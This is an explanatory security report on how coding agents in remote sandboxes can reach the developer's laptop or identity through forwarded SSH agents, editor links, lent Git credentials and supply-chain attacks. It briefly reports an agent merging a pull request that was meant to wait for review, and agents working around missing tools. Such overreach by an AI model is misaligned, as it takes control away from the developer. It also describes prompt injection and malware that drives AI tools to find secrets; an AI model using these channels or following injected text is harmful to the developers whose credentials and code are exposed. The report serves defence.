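# How coding agents in remote sandboxes could reach the developer's own machine

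## What links a remote sandbox to the developer's own machine?

A coding agent is an AI model that reads files, writes code and runs commands to complete a software task. Claude Code, from Anthropic, and Codex, from OpenAI, are two of the best known. The developer describes the task in ordinary language. The model writes code, a program around the model (the harness) runs it, and any errors go back to the model for another attempt. The model is therefore issuing commands on a real computer, often with nobody watching, and with the same permissions as the developer's account there.

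A sandbox is an environment meant to limit what the coding agent can read, change and contact. Some sandboxes are containers, which are groups of processes that the operating system isolates from the rest of the machine and gives their own view of the files and the network. A container still shares the kernel, the core of the operating system, with everything else on the computer. A virtual machine (VM) imitates a whole computer in software and runs its own operating system, so it is harder to break out of directly. A microVM is a stripped-down VM that starts quickly. All of these can run on the developer's own computer. A remote VM runs on a different computer, such as a rented cloud server or a desktop in another room, and the developer uses it from a laptop.

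Developers usually connect from the laptop to the remote VM over SSH (Secure Shell), an encrypted connection for logging in to another machine and running commands there. SSH commonly uses a pair of keys instead of a password. The private key stays on the laptop and the matching public key goes on the remote machine, as Microsoft explains in *Remote Development Tips and Tricks*, part of the manual for its VS Code editor. Many developers load their private keys into ssh-agent, a small program on the laptop that signs login requests on demand. Despite its name, ssh-agent involves no AI, and "key agent" is a less confusing term for it.

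### Why coding agents leave the laptop

The obvious alternative to a sandbox is to approve each command by hand. Willison (2026), in *External sandboxes for coding agents*, calls this a terrible way to work because it is slow and people soon approve everything without reading it. Without approvals or a sandbox, a mistake can damage anything the coding agent can edit. *VSCode’s SSH Agent Is Bananas*, a February 2025 post on the blog of the hosting company Fly.io, warns that a model will change the laptop's system configuration as readily as the project it was assigned. GitLab's *Security considerations for editor extensions* describes deliberate harms that are possible on an unprotected workstation, including theft of passwords and personal files, and "lateral movement", in which attackers use exposed credentials to enter other systems.

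In *How to set up your spare Mac for Claude Code*, the developer ykdojo recommends containers but moved to a separate computer anyway, partly because a container on the main machine still sends its network requests through that machine.

Many developers move their coding agents to another machine for reasons that have little to do with safety. Lhotka (2026), in *SSH Is Not a Desktop*, runs Claude Code on an office desktop while travelling because the tools are installed there and because a coding agent uploads a lot of data to the model. Over hotel wifi, the SSH session then has to carry only keystrokes and text. Domenic (2026), in *My Agentic Coding Setup, July 2026*, wanted Linux, work that continues after the laptop closes, and as few approval prompts as possible. To avoid the prompts, Domenic uses a disposable VM where the coding agents have administrator rights and never ask for permission.

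Lhotka's remote desktop has access to a Kubernetes cluster (a group of servers that run software together) and holds all of Lhotka's code repositories, so it is hardly a sandbox. A developer who chose it for bandwidth has no particular reason to treat it as a possible source of attack.

### From workaround to product feature

In 2026 vendors built this arrangement into their products. VS Code's *Visual Studio Code 1.121* (2026), the release notes of 20 May, introduced "remote agents" as a preview. The editor connects over SSH, or through a dev tunnel (a relay for machines that the laptop cannot reach directly), and starts a long-lived process called the agent host on the remote machine. Sessions continue there when the laptop is closed. GitHub (2026) still listed the feature as a preview in its summary of the May and early June releases. On 26 August, *Introducing the Agent Host for persistent,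 portable agent sessions* (Lourens, Peet and Murtaugh, 2026) announced that the agent host was enabled in the editor's stable edition.

By late November, Microsoft no longer labelled SSH and dev-tunnel sessions a preview. In VS Code's *Run and manage remote agent sessions*, it reserves "preview" for GitHub environments, which make a registered machine reachable through a GitHub account, and "experimental" for sessions on managed cloud machines. It does not describe SSH sessions as "generally available" either. VS Code's *Use the Agents window* lists SSH in a menu alongside containers and the cloud.

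Other companies offer similar features. Anthropic has SSH sessions in beta in an edition of Claude Desktop that organisations configure centrally, and OpenAI's *Remote connections* explains how to run Codex on an SSH host from its desktop app. Developers can also use the same kind of link with microVMs on their own computers. Docker's *Connect ChatGPT to a sandbox* explains how to connect OpenAI's app to one, and k33g_org (2026) connects VS Code to one in *Reproducing the devcontainer DX, but securely with SBX*.

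Figures on how much developers use these features are scarce. Anthropic's *Giving coding agents their own computers* (2026), the notice for a talk by two engineers from the code-editor company Cursor, reports that coding agents with their own VMs produce more than 30% of the pull requests (proposed code changes) that Cursor merges internally. Cursor sells such a service, and its own staff are presumably keen adopters, so the figure shows that these agents can do a large share of one company's work but is weak evidence about the average developer.

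### One laptop, one remote VM

Take a developer with a laptop, a remote VM, one account at a Git hosting service and one production server, which runs the live product. Git is the software that records successive versions of a project's files, and a hosting service such as GitHub keeps the shared copy. The coding agent runs inside the remote VM. (Willison prefers to keep the coding agent outside and send only its commands into the sandbox, so that it cannot modify itself and the boundary is easier to audit.)

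An ordinary working day then involves the connections below. Most of them appear in Domenic's account. The maintenance login in the last row was added for this report and is a fairly common habit.

| Connection | Opened from | What crosses it |
|---|---|---|
| SSH login to the remote VM | Laptop | Keystrokes and terminal text; with agent forwarding on, also requests for signatures from the key agent |
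| Editor connection | Laptop | File contents, edits, terminals, messages back to the editor |
| Coding-agent app | Laptop | Prompts, approvals, results; in some products a credential for the model service and calls to tools on the laptop |
| Preview of the work | Laptop's browser | Web pages from a test server on the remote VM |
| File sharing | Either machine | Logs, screenshots, finished files |
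| Git login on the remote VM | Remote VM | Code, pull requests and comments under the developer's name |
| Fetching finished work | Laptop | The coding agent's code, with the project's configuration files |
| Shared settings | Both, through Git | Settings for the shell, the tools and the coding agent |
| Deployment | Git hosting account | Merged code, which goes to the production server automatically |
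| Maintenance login | Laptop | The developer's commands to the production server over SSH |

A path exists from the remote VM to the production server, although no row in the table joins them. Domenic describes merging a fix from a phone and seeing it on the live site a few minutes later, because the hosting service publishes merged code automatically. A coding agent that can merge code can therefore change the live product without logging in to the server.

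The file-sharing row is also easy to misjudge. Domenic joined the machines into a private network with the program Tailscale and enabled its SSH feature on all of them, with a rule that avoids frequent reauthentication. This setup allows logins from the remote VM to the laptop. Domenic notes that readers can enable the feature on the VM alone if their coding agents never need to fetch files from the other machines.

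### Three kinds of reverse channel

A reverse channel is any connection, credential or file through which the remote VM can act on the developer's laptop or with the developer's identity. Reverse channels differ mainly in how long they last and what closes them.

Live connections work only while the laptop, or a program on it, is connected. One example is agent forwarding, which lets programs on the remote machine request signatures from the developer's key agent. Another is the editor connection. According to *VSCode’s SSH Agent Is Bananas*, VS Code installs a program on the remote machine that connects back to the editor on the laptop and can browse and edit files and start shells on the remote machine. Microsoft warns in *Visual Studio Code Remote* that a compromised remote machine could use the link to run code on the local one.

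Newer products deliberately add live connections. VS Code's *Agent Host architecture* describes tools that the laptop's editor contributes to a remote session, such as browser tools. When the coding agent calls one, the agent host routes the call back to the laptop. In Anthropic's desktop app, some tool servers that an organisation manages start on the laptop and read and write its files, while the session's own commands run on the remote host. With these tools, some of the coding agent's work happens on the laptop rather than on the remote VM. VS Code can also reconnect automatically to some machines it has used before, unless the developer has explicitly disconnected them.

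Credentials stored on the remote machine stay there when the laptop disconnects. Domenic suggests logging in to GitHub on the VM so that the coding agent can open pull requests and work with private repositories. Anthropic's app sends the host the credential that authorises and pays for use of the model, which is why Anthropic leaves SSH sessions off by default in that edition. An idle session keeps this credential in its environment on the host. On Linux and macOS hosts, the remote program shuts down after 30 days without a connection, unless the session ends sooner. Huang (2026), in *If You Run Long-Running Agents, Your VS Code Might Be Leaking Credentials*, lists other logins that developer tools pass along for convenience, including Git credential helpers, cloud accounts, Docker credential stores and Kubernetes settings. Some of these combine a live connection with a credential that can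 outlast it, such as a forwarded Git helper and the password or token it supplies.

Files that the laptop later runs can link it to the sandbox without an open connection or a secret. The developer fetches the finished branch, opens it in the editor, and runs the tests, which are programs. So are build scripts and Git hooks, which Git runs automatically at set moments, such as before a commit. Workspace configuration, the project files that tell an editor or tool what to run, has the same effect but is less visible. In its security guide for VS Code, Microsoft advises developers to check tasks, hooks and the start-up commands of tool servers before marking a project as trusted. Shared settings are another such link, because the laptop's own tools load them. Deleting the remote VM cuts every live connection to it but doesn't affect files the laptop has already fetched.

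### What a reverse channel can give away

The word "escape" can cover three different results of misusing these channels. The coding agent, or whoever is steering it, may act with the developer's identity somewhere else, for instance by pushing code to the Git account or logging in to the production server. It may read data on the laptop. Or it may run code on the laptop, which usually makes the other two possible as well, because a program running under the developer's account can open the developer's files and use the developer's logins. A stolen Git login gives no access to the laptop's disk.

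A program inside the remote VM can use a login that the developer put there, even if the VM is perfectly isolated from the computer that hosts it. Of the harms GitLab lists, moving to a remote VM removes the direct theft of files from the laptop, but lateral movement is still possible if the credentials are in the VM.

Misuse of the developer's Git account can do more harm than hostile code on the laptop. In the example, the laptop may hold little that a backup cannot restore, while the Git account publishes straight to customers. The repair also differs. After misuse of an identity, the developer revokes the credential at the service that issued it and checks what was changed with it. Once hostile code has run on the laptop, the developer can no longer trust any key or file there. Stopping the session is not enough in either case. According to Microsoft's guide, stopping a request does not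 undo completed commands, and resetting approval preferences does not revoke credentials.

### How a coding agent comes to misuse one

Prompt injection is text that makes a coding agent follow someone else's instructions. The agent can encounter it in a web page, a bug report or a code comment. Agentic Software Engineering's *Sandboxing* uses "lethal trifecta" for the three conditions that make this dangerous: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to communicate with the outside. The remote VM in the example meets all three in normal use, because it has private code on its disk, reads web pages and has an open internet connection. Willison expects smaller and cheaper models to be more vulnerable to prompt injection.

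An attack through a compromised dependency does not require fooling the model. Software projects rely on packages that other people write, and coding agents install them routinely. If an attacker has tampered with a package, its code runs on the remote VM with the same rights as the coding agent and can reach the same reverse channels. This happens to well-resourced companies too. Windows Report's *VS Code Gets Remote AI Agents, HTML Preview And Terminal Optimizations* mentions that GitHub linked a breach of its internal repositories to an attack on TanStack, a family of widely used JavaScript packages. The article is about something else and gives the breach one sentence, which does not explain how it unfolded or mention a coding agent. A better-behaved model is little help against such attacks, but a limit on what the remote VM can reach applies no matter who wrote the code.

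The remaining cause is the model's own pursuit of its task. Lhotka finds that when tools are missing on a machine, Claude Code gets stuck or tries to work around the gap. Developers usually want such workarounds, but they become a problem when they use a login or connection the developer had forgotten about. In a small example of overreach, Domenic asked a coding agent to "send a PR for this and get it merged to main". The agent opened the pull request and merged it at once, though Domenic had meant it to wait for review. No attacker was involved, and the instruction, read literally, did ask for the merge. Domenic considers the whole permissive set-up not really safe but says "in practice, it turns out fine", based on one developer's experience over a few months.

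## What can a remote machine do with a forwarded SSH agent?

Suppose the developer in the example has a terminal open on the remote VM and wants to fetch code from a private repository. The Git hosting service accepts an SSH key stored on the laptop. The developer could copy the private key to the VM, but anyone who later controlled the VM could keep the copy. Agent forwarding makes the copy unnecessary because programs on the VM send signature requests to the laptop.

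### How a forwarded login works

Damien Miller's *Secure Shell (SSH) Agent Protocol*, a proposed internet standard since May 2026, sets the rules for requests to the key agent. Miller is a developer of OpenSSH, the widely used SSH software. Under the protocol, the key agent only responds to requests, such as to list its keys or sign a piece of data. Programs on the laptop reach it through a socket, an address in the file system where a program listens for connections. When the developer logs in with forwarding on, the SSH server on the remote VM creates another socket there and links it to the laptop's key agent through the existing SSH connection.

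A program on the VM can then log in to the production server:

1. The program opens an SSH connection to the production server. The two sides agree on encryption keys and on a session identifier, a value that belongs to that connection alone.
2. The program asks the key agent which keys it holds, and receives a list of public keys.
3. The program chooses a key that the server accepts and sends the key agent a login request to sign. The request contains the session identifier and the name of the account.
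4. The key agent, on the laptop, signs the request with the private key and returns the signature.
5. The production server checks the signature against the public key it has on file and lets the program in.

None of these messages contains the private key, and the protocol has no request that would return it. Miller describes the main purpose of a key agent as preventing an attacker who gains access to it from copying the keys. Such an attacker can still use them. The signature is valid whether the developer or a compromised package requested it, and the production server cannot distinguish the two cases.

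The key agent usually cannot identify who is making a request, because the protocol has no authentication of its own. On the VM, only file permissions protect the socket. OpenBSD's *ssh_config*, the SSH client's settings manual, warns that users who can bypass those permissions can reach the key agent on the developer's machine. A coding agent running under the developer's account already has permission to use the socket, and in Domenic's set-up the coding agents also have administrator rights, which let them bypass file permissions.

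Closing the terminal window does not always end this access. The standard allows the laptop's SSH program to keep accepting requests after the session that requested forwarding has closed, and OpenSSH can keep a shared connection open in the background. The VM's connection to the production server can also stay open after the laptop disconnects, because a completed login doesn't need the key agent again.

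### Other servers are exposed before the laptop is

The developer turned on forwarding to reach the Git service, but by default the VM can use every key loaded in the key agent, on any server that accepts one of them. *Restricting SSH agent keys* (Edge, 2022) describes how a user may forward keys for a few known machines when the same keys also open other machines that an attacker wants to reach. The production server in the example is one of those other machines.

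Miller's *SSH agent restriction*, a design note from January 2022, calls the key agent a frequently exploited target. Bernat's *Safer SSH agent forwarding* cites a messaging project's account of a 2019 security incident that involved unsafe forwarding. These attacks predate coding agents and do not depend on them.

To let the VM log in using the forwarded SSH agent, the laptop must run an SSH server, be reachable from the VM over the network, and accept one of the forwarded keys. Many laptops meet none of these conditions, though one set up for two-way logins to share files may meet all of them. The protocol isn't otherwise meant to let a remote program read the laptop's files or start programs on it. A remote program may be able to delete keys from the key agent's memory, which is a nuisance but leaves the key files on disk.

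OpenSSH leaves agent forwarding off by default. Developers can turn it on in a configuration file, but GitHub's *Using SSH agent forwarding* warns them not to do so for every host, since each server they connect to could then use their keys during the connection. The setting is easy to forget, and a developer who added it years ago for use in a terminal may find that it also affects an editor that connects through the same SSH program.

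The standard is stricter than GitHub's guide and advises users not to forward a key agent to any host they do not fully trust. A developer who puts a coding agent in a sandbox has already decided not to trust that machine fully, so the advice rules out ordinary forwarding to it.

### The flaw that did reach the laptop

In July 2023, the security company Qualys showed that a forwarded key agent could let a remote machine run code on the developer's own computer. The flaw, CVE-2023-38408, was in the key agent's support for PKCS#11, a standard interface to smartcards and other devices that store keys. To use such a device, the key agent loads a software library, and on most systems loading a library runs code in it.

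According to OpenSSH (2023), a remote attack required specific libraries on the victim's computer, and the victim had to have forwarded the key agent to a system the attacker controlled. Red Hat's *CVE-2023-38408* adds that the attacker must be able to write to the victim's file system. OpenSSH, which maintains the program and worked on the fix with the discoverers, doesn't list this requirement. According to Red Hat, the attacker's code would run with the privileges of the user running the key agent, normally the developer on a laptop.

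*CVE-2023-38408* (Abbasi, 2023) reports that Qualys built a working demonstration on Ubuntu Desktop 22.04 and 21.10 and thought other Linux distributions were probably exploitable. Red Hat confirmed that code execution was possible in at least some circumstances on Red Hat Enterprise Linux 6 to 9. Neither account describes attacks on real users.

Red Hat gave the flaw a severity score of 9.8 out of 10. That seems high, since agent forwarding is off by default and the attack requires the victim to connect to a hostile server. But a developer who forwards keys to a coding agent's VM has turned forwarding on, and the sandbox is supposed to protect the developer even if that VM is hostile.

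OpenSSH released version 9.3p2 on 19 July 2023, thirteen days after Qualys sent its draft advisory. The release removed the main precondition for the attack and made the key agent refuse, by default, requests from remote programs to load PKCS#11 libraries. Users can also give the key agent an empty list of permitted libraries. When a user asked whether turning forwarding off was enough, Miller (2023), in *Announce*, replied that a local attack would remain possible but highly unlikely, and still recommended the empty list.

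Under the new default, the key agent relies on the laptop's SSH program to identify remote requests. OpenSSH's client has done this since version 8.9, but if the developer forwards the socket with another tool, the key agent may treat a remote request as local.

OpenSSH 10.1 moved the key agent's sockets from the shared temporary directory to a folder in the user's home directory, on both the laptop and the remote machine (OpenSSH, 2025). Before that, a program confined to a few folders that included the temporary directory could have used the keys without anyone intending it. The change helps if the coding agent is also confined inside the VM, but not if it can read the developer's whole home directory there.

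Agent forwarding is still off by default. OpenSSH (2026) listed the changes in version 10.6, released on 6 October, that might disrupt existing set-ups, and none of them concerned forwarding. The newest version in OpenSSH's *Release Notes*, 10.6p2 from 5 November, fixes a different security problem, a way around password checks on some Linux servers. The project now publishes releases more often because AI tools are finding many security bugs, and because several of those bugs were later found independently by other researchers. The developers infer that attackers can probably find them too. A laptop that is several releases behind is therefore a worse risk than it was in 2023, especially if it forwards its SSH agent to a machine that holds a lot of unreviewed code.

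### Limiting where a key can be used

Before 2022, a forwarded SSH agent could not distinguish a login to the Git service from a login to the production server. OpenSSH 8.9 added destination constraints, which let the developer load a key with a list of permitted logins. Each entry specifies the destination, optionally the account, and whether the login must start on the laptop or may pass through a particular remote machine.

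The key agent needs reliable evidence of where a login is going, since a hostile VM could misreport the destination. Each SSH server is identified by its host key, a key pair whose public half the developer's computer records in a file of known hosts. When the developer loads a restricted key, OpenSSH looks up the host keys of the named machines in that file and stores them with the restrictions.

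Session binding lets the key agent identify which connection a request came through. When the laptop connects to the remote VM, the VM's SSH server signs the session identifier with its host key. The laptop's SSH program passes this signature to the key agent, with a note that the connection is for forwarding. The key agent checks the signature and records that later requests on this link come through the VM. According to OpenSSH's *PROTOCOL.agent*, which specifies these additions, the key agent also will not record the same session identifier twice on one link.

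Finally, the data to be signed in a login request now includes the destination server's host key, so the key agent can read the destination in the request itself and compare it with the list. If the request names the Git service, the signature can't be used to log in to the production server. Miller had tried a simpler design without this change. It would have worked with older servers, but someone holding the host key of one permitted server could have vouched for a connection to a different one.

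Suppose the developer uses a single key for everything and loads it with three permissions:

- from the laptop to the remote VM;
- from the laptop to the production server, as the user "deploy";
- through the remote VM to the Git hosting service, as the user "git".

If all the machines involved support the feature, the key agent treats login attempts as follows.

| Attempted login | Result | Reason |
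|---|---|---|
| Laptop to remote VM | Permitted | On the list |
| Laptop to production server as "deploy" | Permitted | On the list |
| Laptop to production server as administrator | Refused | The list allows only "deploy" |
| Remote VM to Git hosting service as "git" | Permitted | The list allows both steps, laptop to VM and VM to Git |
| Remote VM to production server | Refused | The list allows this login only from the laptop |
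| Remote VM to laptop | Refused | The laptop is not a listed destination |
| Laptop directly to Git hosting service | Refused | The list allows Git only through the VM |
| A further machine to Git hosting service, using the VM's link to the key agent | Permitted | The request still arrives through the VM |

The laptop can no longer fetch finished work directly from the Git service, which may surprise the developer. Edge points out the same effect in a longer chain of machines. Adding a fourth permission solves it.

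The constraint helps in the example, but less than the table suggests. The VM can no longer use the key to log in to the production server or the laptop, but it can still log in to the Git service. There, the constraint can limit the account name but not the repositories or actions allowed after login. If the key can push to the branch that feeds the live site, the VM can still change the site through automatic deployment.

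### What the constraints cannot guarantee

Miller acknowledges that a hostile remote machine can use whatever the developer has delegated to it, and that the delegation is "only slightly more trustworthy than the delegate". The machine can also pass its link to the key agent on to other machines, as in the last row of the table. That gives it no new destinations, but a rule naming the VM then permits logins *through* the VM, wherever the program making the request runs.

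Miller therefore regards destinations as much more trustworthy than paths. The host key in the signed request prevents an attacker from disguising the final destination. The identity of the first machine on the path is also fairly certain, because the laptop's own software reports it. But a hostile machine can hide later steps or make the path look longer than it is.

Another practical obstacle is software support. The laptop can log in directly to an older server, but for any login made through the remote VM, both the VM's SSH client and the destination server need the newer protocol. The key agent refuses the login if the request lacks the destination's host key. The developer can update the VM but not the Git service's servers, so the case in the fourth row of the table depends on whether the hosting company supports the protocol. Troubleshooting is also awkward. When the design note appeared,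 the reason for a refusal showed up only in debug logs.

The known-hosts file must contain the right host keys when the developer loads the key into the agent. This is a nuisance with disposable VMs, because a rebuilt machine usually has new host keys, which the developer must record before loading the key again. Miller suggests that organisations use host certificates. A central authority signs the host keys of all the machines, and the laptop needs only the authority's public key.

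Restricted keys also don't work for signing Git commits. The key agent can enforce a restriction only if it can find the destination in the data it is asked to sign, and a commit doesn't contain one. Miller considered a future exception for Git signing, but it would have to rely entirely on the path. A developer who wants to sign commits from the remote VM needs a different key.

Two bugs from 2026 show how the restrictions can fail without any visible sign. OpenSSH (2026) fixed one in version 10.5, released on 11 August. Users can temporarily lock the key agent with a password, but a locked agent wrongly rejected the messages that identify forwarded connections. Remote programs could then perform operations reserved for the laptop. They could use keys regardless of their destination restrictions, and they could add PKCS#11 devices, which OpenSSH had blocked them from doing after CVE-2023-38408.

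The other bug was in a Go library. According to the Vulners vulnerability database entry for CVE-2026-39832, the library left out destination restrictions when it added a key to a remote key agent, so the key worked there without limits. The standard requires a key agent to reject a key that has a restriction the agent does not understand, but the agent could not apply that rule to restrictions it never received. The library now sends all restrictions.

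Since version 10.3, OpenSSH (2026) has let users query a key agent for the protocol extensions it supports. The query is worth running for anyone who uses a key agent other than OpenSSH's own, although OpenBSD's manual for the key-loading program, *ssh-add*, notes that not all agents respond to it.

A blunter method is to run a second key agent that holds one limited key and forward only that agent, which OpenSSH's client settings allow. Miller considered building separate sockets into a single key agent but rejected the idea because it needed a lot of manual configuration and gave no cryptographic guarantee of where a key could be used. For one remote VM, the configuration is manageable, and the VM can't use the developer's other keys even if the destination server is old.

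### Expiry times, confirmations and touches

The developer can also set a time after which the key agent deletes a key. This is useful when a laptop stays connected overnight while the coding agent works. It offers little protection during the working day, because a program needs only a moment to log in, and the session can continue after the key is deleted.

With confirmation turned on, the key agent opens an approval window on the laptop before each use of the key. A login attempt fails if nobody is there to approve it, and an unexpected window at three in the morning would be a useful warning. The window is less informative during ordinary work. Miller wrote in 2022 that it could not show the destination or path of the request, and that an attacker who knew when the user was likely to connect could get approval fairly easily. Coding agents make this worse because they may contact the Git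 service many times in an afternoon, which gets the developer used to clicking "yes". Willison made a similar complaint about approving commands one by one.

Hardware security keys store the private key on a separate device, often a small USB stick. Many follow the FIDO standard and require a touch before they sign. That touch helps against a hostile VM. The keys' best-known advantage, preventing copies, matters less here because agent forwarding does not give the VM copies of ordinary keys either. Not every hardware key is set to require a touch, and OpenSSH 10.5 tries those that don't before those that do, to save the user effort.

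Miller thinks a touch gives "a little more defence" than a confirmation window but is open to the same trick. In a comment on Edge's article, Miller explains that an attacker can wait until the user is about to do something that needs a touch and get another request in first, so that the user's touch approves the wrong login. Destination constraints make this harder because the stolen approval works only for a login the constraints allow. Using both measures is therefore better than using either alone, provided the servers support the constraints.

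### ProxyJump instead of forwarding

Developers often use agent forwarding only to get from one machine to the next. For example, many companies put their production servers behind a jump host, a machine that accepts logins from outside and connects to the internal network. OpenSSH's ProxyJump option lets developers reach those servers through the jump host without giving it access to their key agent.

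With ProxyJump, the laptop first logs in to the jump host and asks it to pass traffic on to the production server. Through that link, the laptop opens a second encrypted SSH connection to the production server. The login to the production server takes place on the laptop, where the key agent answers a local request, and the jump host carries data it cannot read. Oracle's *Using ProxyJump For Access Through a Jump Host* says ProxyJump needs no special configuration on the server. In the comments on Edge's article, Miller says people should "definitely" prefer it to agent forwarding where they can.

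However, the coding agent's VM is a poor jump host because it would need a network route to the production server, which the developer may have good reason to block. The maintenance login in the example already goes straight from the laptop to the server, and it should keep doing so or use a separate jump host.

Developers also commonly forward an agent to copy files. When a developer copies files between two remote machines, OpenSSH's copying program by default sends them through the computer where the developer started the copy. An older option makes one remote machine contact the other directly, but OpenSSH began phasing it out in version 10.6, partly because it requires credentials on a remote machine.

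ProxyJump does not help when a program on the remote VM has to start the login itself, as a coding agent does when it fetches a private repository or pushes a branch over SSH. One of Edge's readers made this point about Git in general. The developer then has to forward access to credentials on the laptop, store a login on the VM, or let a service outside the VM make the authenticated request. With agent forwarding, the coding agent also loses its Git access whenever the laptop disconnects, which defeats much of the purpose of letting it work after the lid closes.

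## Which credentials end up within the coding agent's reach?

A developer who does not forward an SSH key still has to give the coding agent some way to fetch private code and push its work. The remote VM also tends to have access to credentials for the model service, the project's package registry, and perhaps a cloud account. Some of these are copied to the VM, while others stay on the laptop and can be used from the VM while the two are connected.

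### Copied and lent credentials

Many copied credentials are in dotfiles, the hidden files in a user's home directory where command-line tools keep their settings. A developer who logs in to a cloud account or package registry from the VM often leaves a reusable secret in one of these files. Other copied credentials are in environment variables, named values that a program receives when it starts and normally passes on to the programs it launches. Claude Code's own login is also a copied credential. On Linux, Claude Code stores it in a file that only the owner's account can read, which keeps out other users of the machine but not a compromised package running under that account.

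The editor's Git login helper is a lent credential, like a forwarded key agent. Git may need a username and password to contact a private repository over HTTPS, and Git's manual notes that some services accept an access token as the password. Git can call another program for these. Coder's *Using and Configuring GIT_ASKPASS in VS Code* explains that an environment variable tells Git which program to call. In Coder's remote workspaces, the variable may point to Coder's own program, which logs in automatically, or to VS Code's, which needs someone to log in through the editor. Two terminals on the same machine can therefore have different Git access.

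The Git helper exposes more than the key agent does, because it returns the password or token itself instead of a signature for one login.

| Credential | How long the VM can use it | How the developer ends it |
|---|---|---|
| Access token in a file or variable | Until it expires, if it has an expiry date | Revoke it at the service that issued it |
| Private SSH key copied to the VM | As long as any server accepts it | Remove the public key from every server |
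| Forwarded key agent | While the forwarding connection is open | Close the connection and any logins made through it |
| Editor's Git helper | While the editor is connected; the token it returns may last longer | Disconnect the editor, and revoke the token if a program may have kept it |

Deleting the VM destroys one copy of a token but does not revoke the token. GitHub recommends setting an expiry date on personal access tokens, and automatically revokes any that go unused for a year. A token with no expiry date that a coding agent uses every day will never be revoked this way.

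A coding agent can also leak a secret with no attacker involved. Docker describes how an agent connecting a project to an outside service may read the file of secret settings to find a key's name, then copy the key's value into code it commits. Docker cites a report by the security company GitGuardian, which found that AI-assisted code leaked secrets at about twice the rate for GitHub as a whole. Both companies sell protection against such leaks, and the AI may not have caused the difference, since people who use coding agents may also be building more things that need keys.

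### A Git login that came back

In February 2026, Huang reported a lent Git login on a machine that wasn't supposed to have one. The machine was a Raspberry Pi, a small, inexpensive computer, on which Huang ran the AI assistant OpenClaw around the clock, sending it instructions over WhatsApp. OpenClaw had a GitHub token for a single repository, and Huang had turned off agent forwarding. Huang also worked on the Pi using VS Code over SSH, and had signed in to GitHub Copilot, an AI coding assistant.

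The test used a terminal session in tmux, a program that keeps sessions running after the user disconnects. Huang had started the session from VS Code and then closed the editor. In that session, Huang asked OpenClaw to download an unrelated private repository. The download failed with an error showing that Git had tried to reach a VS Code socket, which refused the connection. Huang later reconnected VS Code to debug unrelated code and repeated the request, and this time the download succeeded. VS Code had reused the server program already running on the Pi, which made the socket available to the old session again. Nobody had approved new access or changed a setting, and the logs showed no forwarded SSH agent.

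Huang concludes that developers need to ask what a coding agent can access "right now", because that access changes when they open an editor. The single-repository token worked as designed, but it could not limit a second, broader login on the same machine.

This happened on one person's machine, and Huang explicitly asked for the download, so it does not show whether a coding agent would look for such access on its own. OpenClaw read a repository on GitHub, not files on the laptop. Huang did not report trying to push code or to keep using the login after VS Code disconnected.

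Huang attributes the helper to the Copilot sign-in and calls signing out the most direct fix, but doesn't report testing this. Other editor extensions can also hold a GitHub login. In *Git Credential Helper in Dev Container*, a Cursor user describes signing in through an extension for pull requests while a similar socket-based helper was failing. After signing out of Copilot, it is worth checking from an old session on the VM, with the editor connected, that private repositories are out of reach. Huang also suggests keeping development and long-running coding agents on separate machines, which doesn't depend on knowing which extension is responsible.

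### What thieves took in the s1ngularity attack

In August 2025, attackers stole credentials from developers' machines in bulk by tampering with Nx, a popular tool for building JavaScript projects. According to Strumpflohner's *S1ngularity*, the Nx team's post-mortem, the attackers stole the token that Nx used to publish on npm, the main public registry for JavaScript packages. On 26 August they published malicious versions, which remained available for four hours. Strumpflohner puts Nx's normal use at about 6 million installs a week, and Docker puts it at roughly four million downloads. These figures indicate only how many people the attack might have reached.

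The malicious code ran as soon as someone installed the package. Wiz's *s1ngularity* (2025), an analysis by a cloud security company, lists GitHub and npm tokens, SSH keys and cryptocurrency wallets among the code's targets. The code uploaded what it found to a new public repository in the victim's GitHub account, using the GitHub login already on the machine.

The malware also tried to use the victim's installed AI tools (Claude, Gemini and Amazon Q) to find files likely to hold secrets. Docker explains that the malware started them with their approval prompts switched off, an option all three offer for convenience. The tools were already signed in and could read whatever the developer could, so the malware didn't need to exploit a flaw in them. Neither Docker nor Strumpflohner reports how many secrets the tools found, and the malware also ran its own search, so it is unclear how much the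 tools contributed to the theft.

GitHub disabled the attackers' repositories the next morning, but the contents had already been public for hours. GitGuardian (2025) describes a second phase on 28 August, in which the attackers used stolen GitHub tokens to make victims' private repositories public. Wiz's early count for this phase was more than 190 users or organisations and more than 3,000 repositories (The Hacker News, 2025). Wiz could not confirm that this was the same attacker, since anyone could have picked up the published tokens. Docker also cites a GitGuardian count of 2,349 distinct secrets in 1,079 repositories. More than 1,100 of those secrets were still valid at the time of the analysis.

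Some of the GitHub tokens still worked two days after the theft. GitHub normally revokes tokens pushed to a public repository, but the malware encoded the data before uploading it, which probably kept GitHub from detecting the tokens.

If the coding agent in the example had installed the package on the remote VM, the malware could not have searched the laptop's disk. But it would have found the credentials copied to the VM, and probably a coding agent already running without approval prompts, as in Domenic's set-up. A GitHub token with access to all the developer's repositories would have been as useful to the thieves if stolen from the VM as from the laptop.

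Users could not rule out a compromise by looking for the telltale repository, because GitHub might already have deleted it. In the advisory that Mondoo reproduces, Nx tells users to check their account's log and, to be safe, replace their GitHub and npm credentials and anything that may have been in their environment variables. Keeping few credentials on the VM reduces how many a developer has to replace after such an attack.

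Attackers stole Nx's own npm token by first getting a GitHub token. They got the GitHub token by exploiting a flaw in an automatic job on GitHub Actions, GitHub's service for running such jobs on a repository. This token could write to the repository as well as read it because Nx still had an old default setting, which GitHub had replaced in February 2023 for new repositories only. With write access, the attackers could run the publishing job, which had access to the npm token. Strumpflohner calls it a critical mistake that anyone with access to the repository could publish to npm.

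Nx no longer publishes with an npm token. Its publishing job now authenticates through OpenID Connect (OIDC), a standard that lets one service confirm a program's identity to another, and a person must approve each release. OIDC can also replace long-lived cloud keys on a coding agent's VM. Cursor's *Security overview* describes OIDC tokens that give a VM access to Amazon's, Google's or Microsoft's cloud.

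### Giving the coding agent its own, smaller login

Companies that run coding agents on their own servers have had to decide which credentials to put in each VM. Their designs are useful models for a developer who sets up a remote VM alone.

The first step is to give the coding agent its own identity. GitHub's cloud version of Copilot commits code under its own name and lists the person who started the task as co-author, according to GitHub's *Application card*. Cursor's cloud agents work through a GitHub app that the developer gives read and write access to chosen repositories. On GitLab, they commit as a bot user that belongs to a project's access token, according to Cursor's *Secrets & Network*. The developer can then revoke the coding agent's access without losing their own, and can see from the history who wrote what.

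The second is to limit what the login can reach and for how long. Copilot's cloud agent can access only the repository it is working on and can push to only one branch. GitHub revokes the agent's token when the session ends. In the example, the developer could give the coding agent a token for one repository that expires after a day or a week. A thief could still use the token until it expires, but not to open the account's other private repositories.

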